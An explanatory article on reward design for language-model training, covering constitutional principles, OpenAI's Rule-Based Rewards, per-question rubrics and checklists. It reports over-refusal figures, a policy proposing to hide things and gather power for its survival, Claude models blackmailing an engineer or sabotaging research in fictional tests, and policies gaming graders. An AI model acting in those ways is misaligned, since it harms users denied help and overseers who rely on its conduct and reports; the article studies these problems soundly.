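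The fairest comparison is between two 175-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same questions and pairs of answers, differing only in whether their principles were specific or general. The researchers tested both on nine sets of questions, including one on whether a chatbot would agree that it should shape politics to serve its own goals. The model with specific principles did a little better on average, and the two were nearly level on some traits. On self-identity, however, the model with general principles chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is only weakly connected to the good of humanity. A developer who wants a chatbot not to claim an identity probably needs to write a specific principle against it.

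The general principle also covered things nobody had listed. A reward model trained on it, with a wider set of questions, recognised conventionally harmful answers better than one trained on human labels, even though the first model's training data did not target such answers. The test used 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers agreed.

Kundu and colleagues then trained policies and asked them what they would do if others wanted to take away something essential to their survival. A policy trained with the original Constitutional AI principles suggested hiding the thing and building up its power. One trained on the general principles, plus human helpfulness data, replied that it would not do anything deceptive or harmful just to survive. Crowdworkers found the second policy nearly as harmless in ordinary conversation as the first. The difference between the policies' answers may come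 partly from the questions used to train their reward models. The general reward model learned from 97,706 comparisons on questions about traits like self-preservation, while the original one learned from requests for harmful content.

Two further results show limits on what a short constitution could achieve. Reward models with 52 billion parameters or fewer did poorly on the traits under the general principles, even though the same 175-billion-parameter grader had labelled the data. Without human data on helpfulness, the policy became evasive after about 250 training steps.

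The more serious difficulty is that the grader has to decide what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues expect the grader's interpretation to depend on culture, language and era in a complicated way that comes from its pretraining text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that this may favour the perspectives best represented in that text, and that the bias would be hard to detect before deployment. Adding principles reduces the grader's discretion only if they differ from one another. *C3AI* (2025) applied a statistical selection method to 58 of Anthropic's principles and kept 15 for training, four of them about cultural sensitivity.

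Specific principles make sense where a developer knows what it wants, and a general principle can cover cases nobody thought of. Sparrow's general rule against harm had a similar use.

### Rule-Based Rewards, step by step

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to give the grader much less discretion. They object that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the grader to decide what counts as harmful, while a company running a chatbot has to decide which requests to refuse and in what tone. Their method, Rule-Based Rewards, uses two policy documents to produce a number, which they add to an ordinary preference reward.

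The first document, the content policy, sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The second, the behaviour policy, assigns each category one of three response types. Requests for malware get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to self-harm gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods. The third type, compliance, is for requests that only touch on a sensitive subject, such as classifying a hateful sentence or writing a story in which a character dies by suicide.

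The researchers then broke the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, each a yes-or-no statement about an answer. The same proposition can be good or bad depending on the response type:

| Proposition about the answer | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the model can't comply | Required | Desired | No fixed status |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | No fixed status |
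| Judges the user or the request | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | No fixed status |
| Fully complies | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

Ranking rules use combinations of the propositions to sort answers into five classes. An ideal answer has everything required and nothing undesired. Answers that do the right thing in an imperfect style rank second. Unacceptable and illogical answers rank lower, and answers with disallowed content rank last.

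The grader reads a request, an answer and one proposition, along with a description of the policy and some worked examples, and must reply yes or no. The researchers use its probability of "yes" as a feature, a number in the reward formula. They also estimate the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling. A hard refusal has 20 features, 15 from propositions and five from classes.

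Human input comes mainly through the grader's prompts. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves: 268 for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. They ran the grader on these answers, looked at its mistakes, rewrote the prompts and tried again. They chose a model fine-tuned only for helpfulness as the grader because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

The total reward for an answer $c$ to a request $p$ is

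$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ features, and $w_i$ is its weight. That reward model had seen no requests for unsafe content, so its scores alone gave no reason to prefer a good refusal.

Nobody chose the weights by hand in the main experiments. For each of about 6,700 requests, a language model wrote four answers to order. If the request called for a hard refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two with faults such as scolding, and one containing the forbidden material. Because the researchers had ordered the faults, they knew the correct ranking in advance. They fitted the weights by minimising the average, over pairs of answers, of

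$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to this loss once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the other. Because there are so few weights to fit, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and around 300 requests per category were enough.

### One refusal worked through

Suppose a user asks for a program that steals passwords. The table compares three possible answers. Its numbers are invented, and it includes only four of the 20 features. The four middle rows show the grader's probabilities.

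| | Weight | Brief refusal | Scolding refusal | Working program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward | | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Apologises briefly | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| States that it can't comply | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Judges the user | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Contains disallowed content | −3.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Sum from the rules | | 1.42 | −0.42 | −2.92 |
| Total reward | | 1.62 | 0.08 | −1.42 |

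The preference reward alone ranks the program first and the brief refusal last. With every weight at zero, the loss for the brief refusal and the program would be $1 + 1.50 - 0.20 = 2.30$. The fitted weights reverse the order, and each answer leads the next by at least 1.5 points, so the loss is zero. In the full method, the class features strengthen the effect. Before rescaling, the product of the four relevant probabilities for the ideal class is 0.94 for the brief refusal and less than 0.01 for the scolding refusal.

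The weights are fitted to the total, so they depend on the preference model as well as the policy. If that model had scored dangerous programs twice as high, the weight on disallowed content might have needed to be larger. The researchers also tried hand-set weights, spaced evenly from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for a disallowed one, and the same weights multiplied by ten. The hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals, although they could also make the policy safer.

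### What the rules achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three policies: one trained only for helpfulness, one trained with additional human labels on safety, and one trained with the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which policy had written them:

| Policy | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
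| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a policy has to do well on both to score highly. The policy trained on human labels was the safest but refused about 15% of the safe requests. F1 weights the two kinds of failure equally, so a developer more worried about unsafe answers could reasonably prefer that policy.

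The rule-trained policy leads the helpfulness-only policy by 1.3 points, but the scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the difference could be due to chance. This test included only 70 requests that called for a hard refusal. The gap was much wider on 790 unsafe requests from real users, where an outside classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 95.2% of the rule-trained policy's answers safe, compared with 85.7% for the helpfulness-only policy and 98.8% for the policy trained on human labels. These ratings are better evidence than the team's own automated scores, which use the same propositions as the reward.

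The method depends heavily on the grader. Mean accuracy on the 518 labelled answers rose from 43.8% for the smallest grader through 68.1% and 74.8% to 93.6% for the largest, which was similar in size to GPT-4. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so the smallest grader did worse than random guessing would on average. The largest was right 99.2% of the time on insulting language but only 82.9% on whether an answer fully complied, which requires judging whether it is complete and accurate.

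A grader can be poor at judging individual propositions and still produce a usable ranking. With the smallest grader, the total reward put a flawed answer above the ideal one in only 5.2% of comparisons for hard refusals, but in 32.7% for compliance. With the largest grader, these error rates fell to 0.3% and 1.5%. The fitted weights probably help a poor grader, because a feature that is consistently wrong is still informative if its weight has the opposite sign.

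In training, larger graders mainly reduced needless refusals, while safety stayed about the same. Refusal style was good with the smallest graders, worse with mid-sized ones, and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that a weak grader mostly encourages refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well but also too often.

The same rules can also produce quite different behaviour depending on the mix of requests in training. A larger share of requests calling for refusal made the policy safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Soft refusals were poorly styled at first but improved when the researchers included more requests that called for them, with no change to the rules. Removing the preference reward from safety requests also slightly increased needless refusals.

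The rules could correct a bad preference model. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced needless refusals by 16%. In another run, the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 answers to match the amount of labelling the rules had needed. The policy trained with this smaller set did slightly worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and needless refusals.

### Why the rules go straight into the reward

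Anthropic's constitution and Sparrow's rules were both used to train the policy through a reward model. Mu and colleagues did not train a reward model on their rules because information can get lost in that step. The comparisons used to train the reward model have to cover every instruction in the right proportions.

The researchers' first policy trained on human labels refused every safe request because the instructions had not specified how many safe requests should include a bad refusal. The data ended up with three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. This imbalance affected the policy even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. To correct it, the researchers had to insert refusals by hand, from a list of about 50, into the comparisons for safe requests.

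When the rules are part of the reward, a needless refusal loses points as soon as the policy produces it, regardless of the mix of examples in an older dataset. Corrections are also faster, because a better prompt for one proposition applies to every later answer without collecting comparisons again. However, the grader has to judge answers throughout training, and its mistakes directly affect the reward.

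Mu and colleagues note that safety refusals suit this approach because the desired behaviour divides easily into explicit propositions. Essay quality is harder to divide this way, so they suggest using rules for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities like coherence. They also warn that moving the judgement from people to a language model reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases.

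Errors can also arise before the grader sees any answer, because each request must first be sorted into the right category. Human labels matched the automatic ones for 85% of the requests that the automatic system had marked for compliance. For the other 15%, the reward may have been based on the wrong rules.

Some requests don't fit clearly into any category. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a celebration or building a bomb. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training method based more on the safety of the answer than on the user's apparent intent. The reward penalises answers that violate the safety policy and otherwise favours helpful ones, so a general explanation can score well where detailed instructions would not.

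### Long specifications in current training

Developers now write down far more than rules for refusals. OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, drawing partly on documents it was already using (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that, for a later version, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies, and some of their comments led to changes.

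In OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, which measure how well its models follow the document, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures measure how closely behaviour matches the text, but not how much of the match comes from training on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, relays an OpenAI researcher's assurance that the public document is the full final version, but that training uses additional details to adjust for particular models.

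Anthropic has moved in a different direction from Rule-Based Rewards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes a shift away from training Claude to follow a simple list of principles. Anthropic replaced the list with a long document, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). According to the company's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses this document to produce training material, including documents about the constitution, conversations, model answers and rankings of possible answers. Such rankings could train a reward model, much as the comparisons did in 2022. The meaning of a word like "ethical" in training then depends largely on how Claude interprets it while writing and ranking.

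Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the most detailed account of how the text enters training. In fictional dilemmas, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research. To reduce this, the researchers first trained on examples of Claude facing similar temptations, after a grader had removed those in which it gave in. The bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the company's preference model worked even less well, which the researchers attributed to that model's poor calibration about proper behaviour in such situations.

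Another dataset did much better. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrote each draft reply using the relevant section of the constitution. Training on these replies brought the rate down to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. This method resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites answers under a principle and then learns to imitate the results. Here the constitution guides the writing of examples, and no grader uses it to score replies.

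Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same requests in reinforcement learning with "appropriately aligned rewards", but they don't explain how they calculated those rewards. Outsiders can check the arithmetic of Rule-Based Rewards using the published propositions, prompts and code. Developers have published the newer, much longer texts and some of the training steps, but much of the process that turns those texts into training data and rewards remains private. Kutasov and colleagues list making rewards consistent with the constitution among the problems their methods don't solve.

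## Scoring answers against a rubric written for each question

OpenAI could reuse 21 propositions across thousands of requests because good refusals are much alike. Good answers to most other questions have less in common. If a user writes that their elderly father has chest pain and asks what might be causing it, the answer should tell the user to call emergency services. No general principle about helpfulness or harm spells out that advice, so a developer who wants the reward to depend on it has to write a criterion for this question and different criteria for other questions.

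In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, scoring each answer against a rubric written for that question. Work on prompt-specific rubrics now usually starts from their method.

### One question, sixteen answers

Each training question has its own rubric. A language model wrote the rubric from a reference answer and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, where a pitfall is a likely mistake. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. The policy being trained is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each question, it writes 16 answers, and GPT-4o-mini grades each one against the rubric to produce a single reward. The GRPO algorithm then uses the 16 rewards to update the policy. Training ran for 300 steps.

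In the version they call explicit aggregation, the grader decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The numerator is the same weighted sum as for the deposit question, where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is its verdict, either 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Scoring 16 answers to one question against an average of 7.5 criteria takes about 120 verdicts.

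Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a question with 20 criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than a question with 7. The division doesn't change GRPO's advantages, which don't depend on the scale of the rewards, but it would matter in an algorithm that only subtracts the mean.

Scoring an answer on many criteria instead of a single right-or-wrong check is attractive because it allows partial credit. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues make this argument in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* and test it with rubrics derived from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. They give the grader supporting material that they withhold from the policy. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on rubrics it had not trained on. It also improved on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to those documents, which is stronger evidence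 that it had learned more than how to score well with the grader.

### The chest-pain question in full

An invented rubric for the chest-pain question might have four criteria. The table shows which of them four sampled answers meet.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | 1.0 | met | met | not met | not met |
| Names danger signs | 0.7 | not met | met | met | not met |
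| Explains possible causes | 0.3 | not met | met | met | met |
| Avoids asserting a diagnosis | 0.8 | met | not met | met | not met |
| Points out of 2.8 | | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Reward | | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Advantage | | +0.48 | +0.77 | +0.48 | −1.72 |

The mean reward is 0.527 and the standard deviation is 0.244. For answer C, the advantage is $(0.643 - 0.527)/0.244 = 0.48$.

Training makes answer C more likely even though it never mentions emergency services, the most valuable point in the rubric. C earns 0.7 for naming danger signs and 0.3 for explaining causes, which matches the 1.0 that A earns for giving only the urgent advice, so both are reinforced equally. The most strongly reinforced answer, B, tells the user to call for help but also asserts a diagnosis it can't support.

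C's advantage also depends on the other answers in the group. D scores so low that it pulls down the average and makes mediocre answers look good. Without D, the advantages of A, B and C would be −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71. Adding a fifth answer that meets all four criteria would cut C's advantage from +0.48 to +0.07, while the new answer would get +1.31. So over many groups the policy should still learn to mention emergency services, provided that some of its answers already do and that including the advice doesn't cause them to miss other criteria. But a policy that rarely gives the advice will spend a good deal of training being rewarded for answers without it.

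A larger weight on the first criterion would help, though perhaps less than expected. Any weight above 1.0 puts A ahead of C, but C's advantage in this group becomes negative only when the weight exceeds 1.65. A weight above 1.8, the sum of the other three, is needed to guarantee that every answer with the advice beats every answer without it.

The same thing can happen with the real rubrics. One published example asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric labels both using the formula and stating the safe dose Essential. With the weights set by label, the rubric is worth 5.3 points.

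Suppose one answer applies the formula, shows its working, uses the patient's data, notes that the acidosis is severe, and recommends all 780. A fairly lenient grader would give it 2.7 points, for a reward of 0.51. A second answer recommends 150 and explains why, but omits the calculation. It would get 2.6 points, for a reward of 0.49, so the answer recommending an overdose would receive the higher reward. To prevent this, the safe-dose criterion would need a weight above 4.3.

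### Subtracting points for a fault

Many rubrics take points away for mistakes. The chest-pain rubric could have given −0.8 for asserting a diagnosis instead of +0.8 for avoiding one. The four totals would then be 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and −0.5, each 0.8 lower than before. Subtracting the group's mean removes this shared shift, so the advantages do not change.

However, the positive wording is safer when the score is divided by the total weight. If the negative weight stays in the denominator, the total falls from 2.8 to 1.2. If the penalties outweighed the other criteria, the total would be negative and the best answer would get the lowest reward. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this by phrasing pitfalls as things to avoid and giving them a positive weight.

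The sign of a pitfall's score is easy to get wrong because pitfalls are worded in opposite ways. In the prompt used to generate the medical rubrics, pitfalls begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and carry a weight of −1 or −2, so an answer that meets one has made the mistake. One of the published science rubrics has a pitfall worded so that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about a constant. An answer that meets this criterion has avoided the mistake, but the weight is still −1. Adding 0.9 points for meeting either kind would reward the mistake in the medical case, and subtracting a point would penalize a correct answer in the science case. The researchers presumably made the wording consistent before training with explicit aggregation, but anyone who reuses the published criteria should check each one.

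### Other ways to combine the verdicts

The weighted sum lets any criterion compensate for any other. Several alternatives change this, and they treat the four chest-pain answers quite differently:

| How the reward is calculated | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.48 | +0.77 | +0.48 | −1.72 |
| Overall scores of 7, 8, 3 and 2 from the grader | +0.78 | +1.18 | −0.78 | −1.18 |
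| Nothing counts without emergency services | +0.89 | +1.10 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Half marks without emergency services | +0.79 | +1.06 | −0.42 | −1.44 |
| Item response theory, all criteria alike | −0.30 | +0.90 | +0.90 | −1.51 |

The numbers are advantages. The overall scores in the second row are invented, and the last row depends on a simplifying assumption about the criteria.

**One overall score.** In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the grader reads the question, the answer and the whole rubric, including its labels, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. It can use the criteria as a guide instead of adding them up, so a grader with some knowledge of heart attacks might give C a 3 no matter how many other criteria C meets. It might also give C a 7, and the rating wouldn't show which criterion had decided it. This method needs one call to the grader per answer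 instead of one per criterion, but it gives the grader back much of the discretion that the rubric was supposed to remove.

A developer can also make some criteria mandatory, so that C is discouraged as strongly as it should be. If an answer about chest pain doesn't mention emergency services, its reward is zero, and the other criteria only rank the answers that pass.

The prompt for the medical rubrics seems designed for something like this, because it defines an Essential item as one whose absence makes the answer invalid. But the weighted sum doesn't enforce that definition. In the chest-pain example, an answer that lacks an Essential item loses 1.0 point out of 2.8.

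Strict conditions also have drawbacks. C and D now get the same reward although C is much better. If none of the 16 answers mentions emergency services, they all get zero reward and the policy learns nothing from them. This is most likely early in training, when the signal would be most useful. A single wrong verdict can also remove the whole reward for an otherwise good answer. Shan and Shao describe such conditions as brittle, and observe that systems which revise their own rubrics tend to simplify them. Halving the reward instead of removing it is a reasonable compromise, because it still discourages C while letting the policy learn that C is better than D.

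Another remedy when every answer in a group fails is to help the policy find better ones. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues use rubrics both to calculate the reward and to supply guidance from outside the policy's own attempts. Across 14 tests, they report average gains of 7.0% in mathematics, 5.4% in physics, 8.4% in chemistry and 6.6% in general reasoning over training with automatically checked answers alone.

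### Treating criteria like exam questions

Two exam candidates with the same number of correct answers may not be equally able. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates ability from which questions a candidate gets right and wrong. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) apply it to rubrics in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treating each sampled answer as a candidate and each criterion as an exam question.

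Their model gives every criterion a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When quality equals difficulty, the answer has a 50% chance. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts together:

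$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_{\text{met}} \log P_j(z) + \sum_{\text{not met}} \log\big(1 - P_j(z)\big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right]$$

The last term pulls estimates towards zero, so a handful of verdicts can't produce an extreme reward. A larger $\sigma_z$ weakens that pull. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the question and the criterion's text. After each training step, it adjusts its predictions to the latest verdicts, because criteria become easier to meet as the policy improves.

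The formula doesn't include the author's weights, which express how much each criterion matters. It measures how much a verdict reveals about overall quality. If all four chest-pain criteria had a difficulty of zero and the same discrimination, only the number of criteria met would count. C meets three and A meets two, so training would reinforce C and discourage A.

Giving the criteria different discriminations could correct this. With a logistic curve in place of $\Phi$, answers rank by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they meet, so A would beat C only if the emergency criterion had a higher discrimination than the criteria for danger signs and causes combined. It might not, because many poor answers tell people to call an ambulance, which makes that advice a weak sign of quality even though a life may depend on it.

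Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to rubrics whose criteria all reflect one underlying quality, so that a better answer is more likely to meet each one. The deposit rubric would not qualify, because its word limit makes the other criteria harder to meet.

Where the assumption holds, the method can use information that the weighted sum discards. In the groups studied, all the answers got the same verdict on between 52% and 81% of the criteria. Those criteria add the same amount to every answer's weighted sum, but in the item response model they can still affect how far apart the answers' rewards are. The model also produced 2% to 58% fewer ties between answers, depending on the dataset and policy.

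They trained Qwen3.5-4B with the new reward and with the ordinary weighted sum, and compared the results on four sets of questions. The policy trained on the weighted sum met 73.4% of the criteria on average, and the new reward raised this by 1.7 percentage points. The gain was just as large when they weighted the criteria by the author's points, which seems odd at first because the weighted-sum policy had trained on exactly that measure.

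The improvement was largest where the untrained policy did worst, with gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard and very hard criteria in the medical and science sets. Answers were also shorter, even though a long list of things to include usually makes a policy's answers longer.

These results depend on the model being trained. With a smaller Qwen model the average fell by 0.2 points, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it rose by 0.1. The researchers trained each version once, so their confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs. A difference of 1.7 points on one model could therefore be partly due to chance, although the consistency across difficulty levels makes that less likely.

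The time savings may be more useful than the gains. Grading took longer than any other measured stage of training. The model can pick the criteria that would be most informative about the current answers and skip the others. With half the criteria, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum using all of them, and each training step on the medical and science sets took 24% to 29% less time.

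Two simpler methods keep the weighted sum and adjust the weights during training. POW3R raises the author's weight on criteria where the current answers differ, and DIVA weights each criterion by how much its scores vary. In the same comparison, POW3R finished 0.8 points behind item response theory and 0.9 ahead of fixed weights, so it achieved about half of the gain without the statistical model. POW3R also keeps the author's view of what matters, so I expect it to be the safer choice for a question like the one about chest pain.

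### How much the rubrics helped

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues posted a preprint reporting a 28% gain on HealthBench, a test built from clinical conversations and criteria written by doctors. They revised the paper that October, reporting gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The version published at ICLR 2026 has the same figures as the revision.

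Both gains are relative improvements of the best rubric method over a grader that rates answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The model that wrote the rubrics had seen a reference answer, but that grader had not. A fairer baseline is a grader that compares each answer with the reference before rating it. Gunjal and colleagues describe the advantage of rubrics over this baseline as small but consistent.

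In a further experiment, the training questions came from HealthBench itself. The policy scored 23.9% after training on plain ratings, 31.7% when the grader also had the reference answer, and 35.9% when a model had turned the reference answer into a rubric. Giving the grader the reference answer accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement, and turning it into a rubric accounted for the rest.

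The HealthBench result may also overstate the improvement because GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and evaluation. A policy that had learned to suit its grading tendencies would look better than it was. The multiple-choice test is much less exposed to this problem because it has an answer key, and the gain there was smaller.

Writing the rubric for the question seems to matter. The researchers also trained a policy on the same four criteria for every question (whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and useful), and it did worse than the policies trained with prompt-specific rubrics. The grader has to work out what the correct information is when a criterion is "contains correct information", but not when it is "recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours".

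This may also be why rubrics can help weaker graders. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. The gain was 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it doesn't shrink steadily as graders get bigger.

One overall score still beats the weighted sum in the latest version of the paper. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums "brittle" and hard to tune, though easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the developer. They tested only one policy and one set of hand-chosen weights, so their results are stronger evidence against those weights than against adding up verdicts. The later work on item response theory compares its method only with weighted sums, so it is unclear how the method would compare with an overall score.

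### Checklists and pairs of answers

Trainers can also use a rubric to pick the better of two answers without assigning a reward to either. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. To write the checklists, the model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. It also rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100.

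The policy then wrote two answers to each instruction. The grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every rubric item, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Language models are bad at counting letters or commas, so where a short program could check an item, the researchers averaged the program's result with the grader's score. The answer with the higher weighted average over all items won.

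They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no reward model. It uses the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model, but replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, so the policy itself learns to favour the winning answer.

DPO uses only which of the two answers scored higher, so a one-point lead has the same effect as a 50-point lead. An item's weight matters only if changing it would change which answer scores higher. If the chest-pain answers C and D formed a pair, training would favour C whatever the weight on emergency services.

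The table compares this method with training on other sources of preferences. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. For its looser score, the answer is tidied slightly before it is checked. InFoBench breaks more open-ended instructions into separate requirements.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
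| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |

The fourth row is the most informative. It uses the same grader and also averages 25 scores, but without the checklist, and the trained model did worse than the starting model on all three measures. With the checklist, the trained model did better than the starting model on all three, though by only 0.1 on the strict measure.

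The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five tests, including a 6.4% gain on Arena-Hard, which tests general requests. But the Skywork reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, another general test, and specialised reward models agreed more closely with human preferences on a standard benchmark. Checklists seem to work best when a user asks for several specific things at once.

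Early in the project, the policy sometimes learned to give an overview of an answer instead of the answer, presumably because an overview can touch on every checklist item. To counter this, Viswanathan and colleagues added one item to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material, and suit the context.

Under their definition of a checklist, an answer is acceptable only if it meets every item. But their score, like the weighted sum in *Rubrics as Rewards*, lets a strong result on one item make up for a failure on another.

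### What developers disclose

Chinese laboratories have published some of the clearest accounts of how rubrics are used to train large commercial models. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Moonshot, describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Kimi K2 writes several answers, then grades them by comparing pairs under three sets of rubrics. The core set expresses the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, the prescriptive set is meant to prevent reward hacking, and the third set, written by staff, covers particular kinds of instruction.

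Moonshot can mark some of these rubrics as mandatory, but the model may still weigh them against its own prior judgement, so they are weaker than the conditions in the chest-pain table, where failing one removes the whole reward. Moonshot is stricter when it selects tool-use examples for fine-tuning. Each task has a rubric, and only attempts that meet its success criteria stay in the data.

A model that grades itself could start giving its own answers high scores regardless of their quality. To guard against this, Moonshot keeps training the grader on tasks with checkable answers while the policy trains. This should help the grader recognise sound reasoning, but it is less clear that it also helps it judge a short story. The account of the method includes no experiment that tests these two effects separately.

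*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from Z.ai, describes related ideas without mentioning rubrics in its account of general training. It divides the goal into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on the particular task. It calls correctness a prerequisite for the other two but doesn't explain whether the reward enforces that order. Z.ai combines three kinds of reward: fixed rules, which are precise but cover little; trained reward models, which give steady scores but are easier to exploit; and language models acting as graders, which are harder to exploit but less consistent. It also uses answers written by human experts, because training on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

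According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. It collected training data guided by rubrics, had the policy grade the answers, and used reinforcement learning to train that same network to both write and grade. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with GRPO, then trained the final model to match the output of more than ten of them. The rubrics therefore influenced the released model indirectly, through the specialists it learned from.

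DeepSeek says this arrangement produces "highly robust scoring" and needed only a small amount of human annotation, but it gives no figures for either claim. It also doesn't describe how the verdicts become a reward. Readers can recalculate the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards* from the published weights and criteria, but they can't do this for DeepSeek-V4, so they can't tell whether its training would have reinforced an answer like C.

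## Who writes the criteria and what makes them usable

Language models wrote all the criteria in the main experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, while physicians wrote the roughly 48,000 in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. Both models and physicians can write criteria that sound sensible but provide no training signal for the policy.

### From a vague criterion to usable ones

Suppose a draft rubric for the chest-pain question includes the line "Gives safe and medically accurate advice." This line makes a poor reward, even though few doctors would object to it. The table shows several attempts to improve it.

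| Criterion | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| "Gives safe and medically accurate advice" | It makes two claims, and an answer may satisfy only one |
| "Gives safe advice" | The grader has to know what is safe |
| "Recommends seeing a doctor" | Nearly every answer meets it, including one that suggests an appointment next week |
| "Tells the user to call emergency services now" | None |
| "Names sweating, breathlessness or pain spreading to the arm or jaw as a danger sign" | None |

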